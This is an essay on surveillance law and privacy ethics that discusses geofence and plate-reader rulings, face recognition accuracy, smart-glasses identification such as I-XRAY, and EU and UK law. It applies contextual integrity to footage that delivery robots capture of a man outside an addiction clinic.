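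Justice Samuel Alito, whose *Jones* opinion had started the argument about duration, dissented. He argued that *Carpenter* covered only comprehensive records, spanning a week or more, that phone users could not avoid creating, and that the majority had dropped each of those limits. Only about a third of Google's account holders had turned Location History on. He also asked why bank and card records, which can show payments to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, still get no protection. Kagan left that question largely unanswered. Alito thought the ruling had little practical use because Google had moved the records onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who accepts *Carpenter*, dissented because she thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google.

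### Whether *Chatrie* ends the mosaic theory

On one reading, *Chatrie* makes the theory obsolete. The amount of tracking was decisive in *Maynard*, but if two hours is enough for a search and the quantity of information makes no difference, courts don't need to consider the data in aggregate. Judges only have to classify each technology once, as Orin Kerr suggested they might. Even Kavanaugh, who in 2010 joined a dissent arguing that a series of observations can't add up to a search if none of them is a search on its own, signed Kagan's opinion.

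The other reading is that Kagan extended the theory. She treated obtaining two hours of records as a search largely because police could draw them from an "all-encompassing database", which amounted to "a virtual panopticon". This argument applies the theory's concern with aggregation to the records police could have taken, rather than the ones they took.

The extension reading explains Kagan's reasons better, though the ending reading is right that courts no longer have to count the days of phone data that police obtain. They still have to decide how complete a database must be before every slice of it gets protection. This is easy for phones, because the records cover nearly everything. Davis faced the same question in Norfolk with cameras that miss most of a person's day, and his capability test is still a way to approach it. His remark that linking a driver to one church is not enough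 looks weaker now, since Kagan thought a single trip could be private.

### The split over license plate readers

Before *Chatrie*, nearly every court that considered the issue, including most state courts, had held that searching a license plate database was not a Fourth Amendment search. The Virginia Court of Appeals, for example, ruled in October 2025 that Norfolk's cameras were less intrusive than cell-tower tracking or Baltimore's surveillance planes, even though the city kept the data for 30 days.

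Since June 2026, federal trial judges have disagreed about whether searching license plate camera databases is a Fourth Amendment search. Orin Kerr's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (Reason, 2026) describes the earliest ruling he knew of, *United States v. Riley*, decided in September. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched the plate databases of Culver City and Carson, California, and got four photographs of the defendant's car from each. The judge held that this was not a search because eight photographs did not let the police reconstruct the defendant's complete routes and revealed nothing about his family, politics or religion.

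On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma ruled the other way. A sheriff's deputy had noticed a car with a California plate changing lanes without a signal. He looked it up in Flock's national database and found more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, reports that Hill accepted that plate readers are less detailed than phone records, but thought they became a constitutional problem when police could passively record people's whereabouts over an extended period and search those records for any purpose. She answered the argument that cars are in plain view by saying that phones also move through public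 places.

In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama was not persuaded by Hill's reasoning. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), Lewis wrote that the database gives only "a snapshot" of a car at a particular moment, and that he could not speculate about what Flock's system might do in the future.

The size of the network helps explain why these judges disagreed, but the number of sightings does not. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, which is less than the average for Schmidt or Arrington. Davis assessed 176 cameras in one city, whose police now share their data only with other agencies in Virginia, while Hill assessed a database that followed a car across state lines. Sanders recounts that in May 2025 Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion.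 The sheriff said they were worried for her safety. A judge who considers only the local cameras will miss searches like this.

Whether police had a reason to look may also have mattered, although strictly it should not affect whether there was a search. The officers in *Riley* were investigating kidnappings, while the deputy in Oklahoma had little basis for suspicion beyond a lane change and an out-of-state plate.

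Commentators disagree about how the courts will treat Flock cameras. The law professor Matthew Tokson, in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026), argues that recent federal and state cases indicate that using the cameras without a warrant is unconstitutional. He also notes that more than 80 cities have cancelled their Flock contracts or declined to renew them. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) still considers the challengers unlikely to win, and a Flock spokesman told reporters that Hill's ruling went against the overwhelming weight of authority. The spokesman is right by number of cases, but most of those judges ruled before *Chatrie*.

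In a lecture that Stanford published as *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), Orin Kerr argues that courts can coherently hold only that searching the cameras' records is always a Fourth Amendment search or that it never is on public roads. If the answer depended on how many cameras a town had, police would stay just under the limit. If it depended on combining sightings from different cameras, officers would struggle to know when they had conducted a search. He thinks most people will want something in between, but that courts will end up at the extremes.

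Appeals courts will have to settle this. The Eleventh Circuit heard argument on plate readers in July, and the Fifth Circuit in the autumn. In September, Bilyk (2026) reported in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate* that a challenge to Illinois's cameras was about to reach the federal appeals court in Chicago. Smalley reported in October that *Schmidt* is also under appeal. It goes to the Fourth Circuit, which is bound by its own Baltimore ruling and had split seven to seven over whether the police searched Chatrie's records.

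Judges have long disagreed about whether police need a warrant to watch one place with a camera fixed to a utility pole. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed police to film the outside of a suspect's house for about 18 months without a warrant, because any passer-by could have seen the same things. In *People v. Tafoya* (2021), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to film a property for three months, including an area behind a fence. In 2025 a federal judge in Virginia allowed two pole cameras that recorded a man's visits to his girlfriend's business, because they captured only one aspect of his life. By that reasoning, police could film a clinic's door for months, because they would learn who its patients were but little else about them.

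### Comparing how often each system sees a person

Davis gave weight to the fact that *Carpenter* involved 30 to 50 times as many observations a day as Norfolk. The table compares the main systems and the hypothetical robot fleet from the earlier calculation.

| System | Observations per person per day | Precision | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plate database (Oklahoma) | Under 2 | A point on a road | Search |
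| Norfolk plate readers | 2 to 3 | A point on a road | No search |
| Robot fleet | 3 (assumed) | A 200-metre square | None yet |
| Phone-mast records (*Carpenter*) | 101 | One-eighth to four square miles | Search |
| Google Location History (*Chatrie*) | 720 | About 20 metres | Search |
| Baltimore planes | Near-continuous in daylight | A dot for each person | Search |

The number of readings per day is a poor guide to how much a location record reveals. Two hours of Google's Location History contains about 60 readings. Norfolk's 21-day database holds roughly 42 to 63 sightings of each plaintiff, at two or three a day. The totals are similar, but Google's readings show a continuous path to someone's door, while Norfolk's sightings show scattered junctions.

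Precision can also make up for infrequent observation. A phone mast might log the man a hundred times without showing whether he went into the clinic or the bakery next door. A robot that passes as he opens the door would capture this in a single image, though the fleet's stored squares would not show it.

### What the tests mean for a fleet's footage

The police might ask the delivery company for a ten-second clip of a road accident outside the clinic, images of everyone near the clinic between ten and eleven, or every sighting of the man in the past month.

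Under Davis's capability test, probably none of these would be a search today. Three sightings a day is about the Norfolk rate, and real fleets in 2026 see most people less often than that. Two differences could change the answer. A fleet moves, so over several months it could cover far more streets than Norfolk's fixed cameras. Robots also see people on foot, at the doors they use, whereas Norfolk's cameras lose track of them once they park.

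Hill's reasoning would probably require a warrant for the month of sightings but not for the clip. Kagan's reasoning, if it applies to cameras at all, would require one for all three requests, as long as the company's database was complete enough. If *Knotts* still governs public streets, none of the three requires a warrant. The *Knotts* argument would not work for footage from inside buildings, such as video recorded by a hospital robot or camera glasses.

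Of the three requests, the one for everyone near the clinic is most like the geofence in *Chatrie*, because police would choose a sensitive place and ask who was there. It would also be the worst for the patients, although it covers only an hour.

Treating every police request for robot footage as a search would be awkward, because police regularly ask shops for security footage and Roberts said in *Carpenter* that he was not disturbing conventional cameras. A clip from one robot at a known time and place looks much like a shop's footage, while a search of the whole fleet's records for one person looks much more like *Carpenter*. A rule based on that distinction would face Kerr's objection that rules about combining data are hard to apply. The objection seems weaker here, since a fleet's software can log each search that links sightings, whereas a detective's reasoning can't be logged. No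 court has adopted such a rule for robots.

### Why the third-party doctrine fits bystanders badly

The government's other argument in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* was the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no protected interest in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone customer had dialled.

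Roberts refused to extend the doctrine to phone-mast records, because they reveal far more than deposit slips do and people cannot take part in modern life without a phone. Kagan refused to extend it to Location History for similar reasons. The government argued that users chose to turn the feature on, but Kagan pointed out that Google had prompted them repeatedly, had warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it, and had not told users how often it would record their location.

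The man outside the clinic can rebut the claim that he shared his data voluntarily much better than Chatrie could, because he was never a customer and gave the company nothing. Coin Center's *flock is different* makes the related point that people can switch off location tracking or leave a phone at home, but the law requires drivers to display a license plate. Most people can't avoid showing their faces in public either. If people lose protection by sharing information voluntarily, bystanders have lost less of it than anyone else in these cases.

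Police do not need the third-party doctrine to get around this, though. They can argue, as in *Knotts*, that the man let everyone on the pavement see him, and that the company is simply a witness. Alito similarly argued in *Chatrie* that a man who writes a private memoir of his crimes does not own the fact that he was at the credit union, and that police may ask his proofreader about it. By the same reasoning, they may ask a courier who she saw outside the clinic.

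In *Carpenter*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that phone companies are not typical witnesses because, unlike a nosy neighbour, they are "ever alert" and their memory is almost infallible. That description fits a robot company fairly well if it keeps footage for a long time, at least on the streets where its robots are. It fits much less well if the company deletes footage within an hour, and a court could reasonably treat the two cases differently.

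None of these rulings stops a company from volunteering its footage. If the delivery company sends the police a clip on its own initiative, the man usually has no constitutional claim, no matter how revealing the clip is.

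## Identification and anonymity among strangers

A man leaving an addiction clinic has some privacy mainly because few people on the pavement know who he is. A machine that can identify him by his face removes that protection, even if it sees him only once and nobody links that sighting to other sightings.

### How a machine puts a name to a face

Face recognition software first detects the faces in an image, then crops each one and rotates it so that the eyes are level. A neural network converts each crop into a vector, a list of numbers. Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* describes a system that used 2,048 numbers per face. Engineers train such networks on millions of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person give more similar vectors than pictures of different people.

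The software next compares the new vector with those in a gallery, a database of faces that usually have names attached. A common measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way. If the best score is above the operator's chosen threshold, the software reports a match. A lower threshold produces more wrong names but misses fewer people who are in the gallery.

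The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition. Its *FRVT 1:N report* (2021) gives two error rates for searches against a gallery of enrolled faces. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. Both rates depend on the match threshold and the size of the gallery.

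The best face recognition systems are now very accurate on good photographs. In NIST's recent tests with mugshots and a gallery of 12 million people, they failed to find the right person in roughly one search in a thousand, at a threshold that gave a false match in three of every thousand searches for people outside the gallery. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had come first in all the mugshot tests and had cut its errors in matching visa photographs at borders by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

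Mugshots show a person standing still and facing the camera in even light. A delivery robot would record people from knee height as they move, and some may be wearing hats. In NIST's tests, face recognition error rates are many times higher for kiosk pictures in which people do not look straight at the lens than for mugshots. But a robot records many frames as it passes, and the software needs only one clear frame to identify someone.

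### Wrong names in a crowd

Vendors often quote error rates for comparing one face with one photograph, as a border gate does. ROC (2025), an American vendor, reports such results at a false match rate of one in a million. Searching a gallery requires a separate comparison with every face in it, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. If the false match rate is *f* and the gallery holds *N* people, the chance that a stranger who is not in it is falsely matched at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

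Suppose 10,000 people pass a fleet's cameras in a day, 20 of them are in the gallery, and the software recognises 18 of those. The table shows what happens to the other 9,980 people at two false match rates. It assumes that the extra people in the larger gallery live elsewhere.

| Gallery | False match rate per comparison | Strangers given a wrong name | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
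| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 99 | 15% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 6,300 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 95% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 99 | 15% |

The wrong names outnumber the right ones in three of the four rows because so few of the people in the street are in the gallery. The table overstates the software's performance in one respect, because it doesn't account for the additional people among the 20 whom a stricter threshold would miss. It also assumes that all pairs of strangers are equally likely to be confused, but relatives and people of the same age, sex and ethnicity are more likely to match.

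Police in Cardiff had results like those in the first row when they scanned crowds at the 2017 Champions League final. The system gave 2,470 alerts, and 2,297 of them were wrong. Results have since improved. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and counted 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, though the force considered the number too small to support conclusions about bias.

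The base-rate argument is therefore weak against a careful operator with a short list and a strict threshold. It is much stronger against someone who searches for everybody, because the gallery is then enormous. Web face-search services usually avoid the problem by returning a ranked set of candidates for the customer to choose from, but the customer may choose the wrong person. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, although he had not been there during the theft, after a search with a blurry still from the shop's camera returned his driving licence photograph.

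A man at a clinic has as much reason to fear a system that identifies him correctly as one that misidentifies him, so more accurate software will not remove the risk to his privacy.

### Names without faces

A hat or mask does not guarantee anonymity, because software can also use gait recognition, which compares the way people walk, usually from their outlines or the movements of their joints. In 2024 Chao Fan and colleagues reported that their system ranked the right walker first in over 85% of searches on GREW, a dataset of outdoor footage from hundreds of cameras. The only candidates were people already in the dataset, so the test did not measure performance on an open street with many unknown walkers. Identifying someone by name also requires gait recordings of named people, which are scarce compared with named photographs.

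Clothing is useful for recognising someone over a shorter time. Software can follow a person in a grey coat across several cameras in an afternoon, but its accuracy drops sharply once people change clothes. A number plate is almost as identifying as a name to anyone with access to the vehicle register, such as the police, though a delivery company normally lacks that access. Knowing a few places and times where someone has been can also be enough to single them out, as the location studies showed.

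Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, offer another way to identify strangers, without a database of bodies. They can read a lanyard, a school badge or the name on a plumber's van. In 2024 Batuhan Tömekçe and colleagues gave such models ordinary-looking pictures from Reddit, and the best one inferred personal attributes such as location, age and income with up to 77.6% accuracy. Weidi Luo and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 could place about 60% of a small set of photographs within a mile of where they were taken. Neither team asked the models for names. But if a model can pick out a hospital lanyard, an address and a rough age, an AI agent may have only a few people to look up.

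A company could obey a ban on face recognition and still identify people in other ways, unless the rule also bans identification itself.

### Face search in camera glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used products already on sale to build I-XRAY, a system for identifying strangers. Ray-Ban Meta glasses streamed video to a computer, which picked out faces and sent them to PimEyes, a public search engine for faces. A language model extracted a likely name from the web pages PimEyes returned. The program then looked the name up in databases of addresses and relatives and sent the results to the wearer's phone.

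Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*, recounts that the students found strangers' names, workplaces and home addresses, and in several cases approached people and confirmed the details in conversation. They did not release the code. Their video shows that no part of the method was secret or expensive, since the glasses cost about $250, but because it demonstrates successes, it does not show how often the method fails.

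Meta did not supply the face search in that project, but it has considered offering its own. In February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*, an internal document described a feature called Name Tag, which Meta would introduce at a conference for the blind before offering it to everyone. nextpit reported that it might cover public figures, people with public Facebook or Instagram profiles, or accounts already connected to the wearer. If it covered only connected accounts, the man at the clinic could be identified by his friends, who would probably recognize him anyway. Any wearer could identify him if it covered public profiles and he had ever left one public.

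In June WIRED found facial recognition code for Meta's smart glasses in the Meta AI app. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the code was on 50 million phones and had been in the app since January. It could turn a face into a vector, compare it with stored vectors, alert the wearer to a match, and save unrecognised faces to the phone. Next Reality reports that an outside researcher got it to announce "Person recognized" after adding a face by hand. Meta had never switched the feature on for ordinary users.

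Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day and called the work "purely exploratory". In *VICTORY*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) pointed out that the company had not ruled out bringing it back.

As of late 2026, Meta's glasses offered buyers no face identification feature. Sunglass Hut's guide for shop staff, *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, says the Ray-Ban and Oakley models don't have the technology. In *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report that the glasses Meta announced in September included a version without a camera, and they don't mention face recognition. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, wrote that the company was reportedly testing a "super-sensing" prototype. In October, US senators again asked Meta to explain how it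 was reducing privacy risks, according to Dent (2026) in *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues that governments can handle most of these fears with the laws they have. Every US state has a law on recording conversations, and people once raised similar fears about phones with cameras. This is a good reply to calls to ban the glasses because they record, but it does little to address I-XRAY, because a law on recording conversations does not apply to someone who takes a silent picture of a stranger and looks up their name.

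### The claim to be unknown in a crowd

The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin gave the best-known legal argument for anonymity in *Public Privacy* (2002), an article about police cameras. He accepted that people outdoors expect to be seen, but argued that they also expect to remain nameless members of a crowd as far as the government is concerned, and that the Fourth Amendment should protect this expectation. On his view, police would need a justification for singling someone out, even in public.

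Slobogin's argument gives the man at the clinic a claim to privacy that the rule about visibility does not, because letting people see his face did not tell them his name.

In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger go further and call for a complete ban. They argued that faces are harder to hide or change than other identifiers, that huge collections of named photographs already exist, and that operators can add face recognition to existing cameras. They thought ordinary safeguards would fail because each convenient use makes the next seem normal. This argument is partly a political prediction, and the London police's move from occasional trials to millions of scans a year gives it some support, though it doesn't show that every use is wrong.

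Face search lets a stranger learn a person's name while remaining a stranger to them. In a small village, where everyone can name everyone, recognition is usually mutual. A villager whom the baker recognises can name the baker too, and knows who has seen him. Village life is therefore weak evidence that nobody has a right to be unknown. It shows that people can live without anonymity, but the lack of it was hardest on those who did not fit in or had something to hide, which is one reason some of them moved to cities or travelled to a clinic in the next town.

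If a friend passes the clinic and recognises the man, she has identified him just as a machine would, perhaps more reliably, and she has done nothing wrong. So identification can't be wrong in itself. But she knows him because they have met, and he had some influence over that. Someone with I-XRAY can name any number of people they have no connection with. The man can reasonably claim that strangers should not be able to get his name just by looking at him, and a friend recognising him doesn't conflict with that claim.

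Comparing a robot to a witness supports searching its footage for one face after a crime, but not naming everyone it sees beforehand. If someone is attacked outside the clinic, most people think that anyone who saw the attacker should help identify him. A robot's footage could also identify him, probably better than a witness could, since mistaken eyewitnesses have contributed to many wrongful convictions. But a witness answers questions after a particular event, about the person involved in it. She does not check the name of every passer-by in case one of them later turns out to be interesting.

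Blind users are the most serious test of the claim to anonymity, because it may burden people who are already at a disadvantage. In July Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that blind people's most common request was to know who was in the room with them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, quotes him as adding that they want to recognise people they know and are not asking for a global database. People with brain injuries had asked for the same help with their memories. Senator Markey's office (2026), introducing a letter from three senators opposing Meta's plans, acknowledged that the technology may offer real benefits to blind users.

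A device that tells a blind person which friends are in the room gives them information that sighted people already have. It acts like a sighted person's memory for faces, provided that its gallery contains only people who have met the wearer and agreed to be included. But the software has to convert every face in view into a vector before it can tell which ones belong to friends. Strangers lose little privacy if it deletes their vectors at once, but they lose more if it stores them, as code that Meta has removed could do.

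The company may also learn more than the wearer does. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, warned that Meta could track members of the public even if it showed each wearer only a few names. That risk is much smaller if the gallery and the comparison stay on the wearer's phone and outsiders can verify this.

The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026), which 75 organisations signed, focused on other wearers, including immigration agents who pick out people by ethnicity and men who track former partners. These are reasons against a product that names strangers. They apply less to a gallery of consenting friends, although an abuser might pressure his partner into agreeing. The coalition's distrust is understandable, since a company that launched a general product at a conference for the blind would be using its most sympathetic customers to introduce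 it.

### How the law treats identification

American constitutional law has no separate rule for identification, but European law treats naming a person as a further step that needs its own justification.

The EU's AI Act forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. This means comparing people's bodies or faces with a database, from a distance and without their involvement, quickly enough to act on the result. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It allows exceptions where the use is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

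- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law that permits the use. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

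The ban covers the police but not companies. A delivery firm that identified pedestrians for its own purposes would instead have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. The Act does forbid anyone to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage.

The other gap is that police who search recorded footage later fall under milder rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules while leaving the ban alone. In March 2025 Hungary let its police use face recognition against people at banned gatherings, including Pride marches. Lawyers disagreed about whether this broke the Act, partly because it was unclear whether the police would search live. Being identified and fined a week later is not much better for a marcher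 than being stopped on the spot.

The European Court of Human Rights had already condemned a similar use of face recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. Russia's records did not mention face recognition, but the European Court inferred that police had used it, because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly and the government did not clearly deny it.

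The judges found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. They held that live face recognition needs the highest level of justification, which a peaceful and harmless offence could not provide. They did not forbid its use against serious crime. The judgment bound only Russia, which had left the Convention in 2022, so it had no practical effect in Moscow. Courts in other European states can still treat it as persuasive when they interpret the same rights.

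English judges have been more permissive. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police for comparing faces in Cardiff crowds with lists of several hundred people in 2017 and 2018. The system almost immediately deleted the data of anyone it did not match. The judges still held that it had interfered with his private life, even though no officer ever saw his name or picture. Under that ruling, a machine can invade privacy before any person looks, at least when it processes face vectors.

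Bridges won in the Court of Appeal in 2020 because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a list and where to put the cameras, and because the force had not properly checked the software for bias. But the judges thought the scanning itself was proportionate. They considered its effect on Bridges negligible and refused to give it more weight because many thousands of others were scanned too. This is Sentelle's argument that zeros add up to zero, applied across people instead of across days. It seems weaker here than the court thought, because Selinger and Hartzog worry about a harm to the whole crowd, which can no longer assume it is anonymous, and no one person experiences that loss.

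Parliament did not pass a statute in response. The College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022, and forces have since relied on that guidance, their general powers, and data protection and human rights law. Police bought more camera vans while the law remained unsettled. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework. In January 2026 Shaun Thompson, a London youth worker whom officers had stopped in 2024 after a false match, and Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court.

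### Detecting without identifying

These arguments and rulings support a norm that machines in public may detect people, and track them for as long as safe movement requires, without identifying them. A delivery robot can follow this norm and deliver just as well, and a car can follow it and still obey a police officer's hand signals.

A norm against identifying strangers should also forbid linking sightings of a bystander across trips. An operator that labels a man "person 14" and applies that label whenever he appears over a month has singled him out as effectively as one that knows his name. The norm also has to cover later searches of the footage, because a robot without face recognition can still supply pictures to someone who has it.

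Companies can make the norm against identifying strangers easy to check by leaving face-matching software off the machine, which is more convincing than promising not to turn it on. In the case of its glasses, Meta could truthfully say that no customer had the feature, even though millions of customers were carrying the code. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) separates photographs that a wearer saves from AI features that only interpret the scene, but those features could still name a stranger without keeping a picture.

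The search for a missing child is the hardest use of face recognition to refuse. Searching for one face also avoids the base-rate problem. If the software wrongly matches one face in a million, scanning 10,000 faces a day would produce a false alert about once every hundred days. But every robot would need to carry the software all the time, and it could later be given a different list of people to find. Some missing adults don't want to be found, and a violent husband can report his wife missing. The official reason for the Texas search for a woman after an abortion was also her safety.

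Those dangers suggest that a delivery company should never decide whom to look for. A court or another independent body could approve a search for one named person, in one area, for a few days, as the AI Act requires of the police. The company could then search the relevant footage on its servers without changing the robots. This would be slower than live alerts. Because speed matters when someone has abducted a child, a legislature might reasonably allow live searches for that purpose alone.

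Searching for wanted people raises the same questions, but it is less urgent and there is much more pressure to extend the list. The operator of a fleet that looks for murderers could make it look for people with unpaid fines by changing one file. The EU's list of serious offences is a reasonable limit, and Glukhin's fine shows what can happen without such a limit.

An accessibility exception should depend more on whose faces are in the device's gallery than on whether the wearer is disabled. Users should not have to prove they are blind, and many sighted people also forget names. A device that recognises only people who agreed to be in its wearer's gallery, compares faces on the device and deletes the rest would give blind users most of what Bosworth said they asked for. It would identify the man outside the clinic only to wearers whose galleries he had agreed to join.

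## Contextual integrity: judging each flow of information by its setting

A ban on naming strangers covers only one of the things an operator can do with what its robot sees. The man outside the addiction clinic may also care who watched him through the robot, whether his picture went into a training set, and who heard about him afterwards. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, an alternative to dividing situations into public and private, is the main attempt to address all of these concerns with one method. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that public surveillance violates a right to privacy because it breaks the norms of the settings that people's information comes from.

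The theory does not equate privacy with secrecy. Tenants tell landlords about their income and patients tell doctors about their drinking, and nobody thinks they lose privacy by doing so. What matters is whether information flows appropriately, which means in line with the norms of a social context such as health care, education or friendship. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, holds that a norm is complete only if it has a value for each of five parameters:

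- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender, who passes it on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes, such as consent, confidence, sale or legal compulsion.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Consent is only one example. Another comes from the Fourth Amendment, which lets information pass to the police on condition that a judge has found probable cause. A third is reciprocity, which Nissenbaum uses against the argument that street cameras are acceptable because any passer-by could have seen the same thing. People can look back at a passer-by but not at a camera's operator. Reciprocity also partly answers the puzzle about Mrs Aremac, the old lady at her window. If she began watching from behind net curtains every day,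 most of her neighbours would probably start to think of her as a snoop.

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, set out a procedure for judging a new practice. The evaluator identifies the context, describes the flow using the five parameters, and checks it against the norms that apply. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or no norm covers it, the evaluator asks who gains and who loses, including in power, how the practice affects values such as fairness and liberty, and whether it serves the purposes of the context.

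The question about purposes sets the theory apart from ordinary weighing of interests. Patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers them and other people. Confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of health care as well as patients' own wishes. The same reasoning sometimes supports disclosure against a patient's wishes, for example when a doctor has to report an infectious disease to public health officials.

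### Five flows from the clinic door

In each of these flows the subject is the man and the sender is the delivery company or its robot.

| Recipient | What it gets | Condition | Compared with existing norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation system | His position and speed, and the label "adult" | Needed to avoid him, gone within seconds | Conforms |
| Remote operator | Live video of his face and the clinic's sign | The robot is stuck | Breach |
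| AI training set | Stored images | The company wants better software | No settled norm |
| Police | A clip of one crime, or everyone at the door that morning | They ask | Depends on the request |
| Employer | The fact that he visits the clinic | The employer asks | Breach |

Pedestrians constantly watch each other's movements so as not to collide, so the flow to the navigation system needs no further defence.

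The remote operator breaches the norm of reciprocity, because the man can see the robot but not the operator. The evaluation still mostly favours the company, because a stuck robot blocks the pavement, which is worst for people in wheelchairs, and someone has to free it. But the operator needs to see only the kerb, the parked van and that a person is there, not the person's face. If the robot blurs faces and signs before it sends the video, and nobody records it, there is little left to object to.

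The theory has more trouble describing the training set. If the company collects the images and then trains its own model on them, the images haven't moved to a new recipient. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. She was thinking of companies that obtain data by buying other companies, but the extra parameter seems just as necessary for describing training.

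Raw sensor data is also hard to judge this way, because norms depend on the type of information. Nissenbaum admits that they don't apply to data without meaning, such as bare GPS coordinates or signals from a motion detector. A LiDAR point cloud is probably like this until software turns it into "a man at the door of an addiction clinic". A sensible solution would be to judge raw data by the most revealing thing its holder could easily derive from it.

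On that basis, training on examples of people stepping out of doorways does well because it makes pedestrians safer, including this man. An archive of faces at clinic doors fails because it could keep patients away, which would work against the purposes of health care.

Under the existing norm, witnesses help the police after a crime. This covers sharing a clip of an attack outside the clinic, but not a list of everyone who left the clinic between ten and eleven. Sharing the list needs a stricter condition, such as a judge's approval, whatever constitutional law turns out to require.

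In the employer's case, the man would lose under Prosser's torts. Under contextual integrity, it is no defence that only one person heard, since an employer is one of the worst recipients for this information. If the man drives a school bus, though, the employer has a serious interest in knowing, and simply weighing interests might favour telling. But telling would work against the purposes of health care, because if drivers lose their jobs after being seen at a clinic, those with a drug problem will avoid clinics and keep driving. An employer worried about drivers' drug use can use medical checks that the drivers know about.

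### A pavement has no single context

The employer's case was easy partly because the norms of health care applied. They do not settle the delivery company's case, because the company is not a doctor and the man was on a pavement. In *What's appropriate?!*, the philosopher Lena Fiedler illustrates the difficulty with a Berlin park where joggers, dog owners, elderly women and drinking teenagers follow different norms. A robot that behaved the same way towards everyone would reflect the norms of whoever designed it, while one that adapted to each person might stereotype them, for example by addressing elderly women in German and assuming that a person of colour speaks English.

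In a dispute, each side would pick the context that suits it. The delivery company would compare its robot to a courier, and the man's lawyer would compare it to a private detective. Such comparisons can also backfire. Nissenbaum once argued that search histories should be confidential because searching the web is like using a library. Diamantis, a law professor, replies in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that libraries also require proof of identity before they issue a card, so Google could use the same comparison to demand identification from everyone who searches. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, adds that someone could have compared web search to magazines or television news, where openness is the norm. If a practice matches a badly chosen comparison, it counts as conforming and nobody evaluates it further.

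Nissenbaum has two replies. First, she warns against thinking of contexts as places. Roles, activities and purposes make up a context, and within ten minutes the man is a patient, a pedestrian and a bus passenger. On this view a pavement can have several contexts, because the evaluator judges each flow separately. Second, she wrote in 2019 that an evaluator doesn't need an older practice for comparison, and can map the flow and then assess interests, values and purposes directly.

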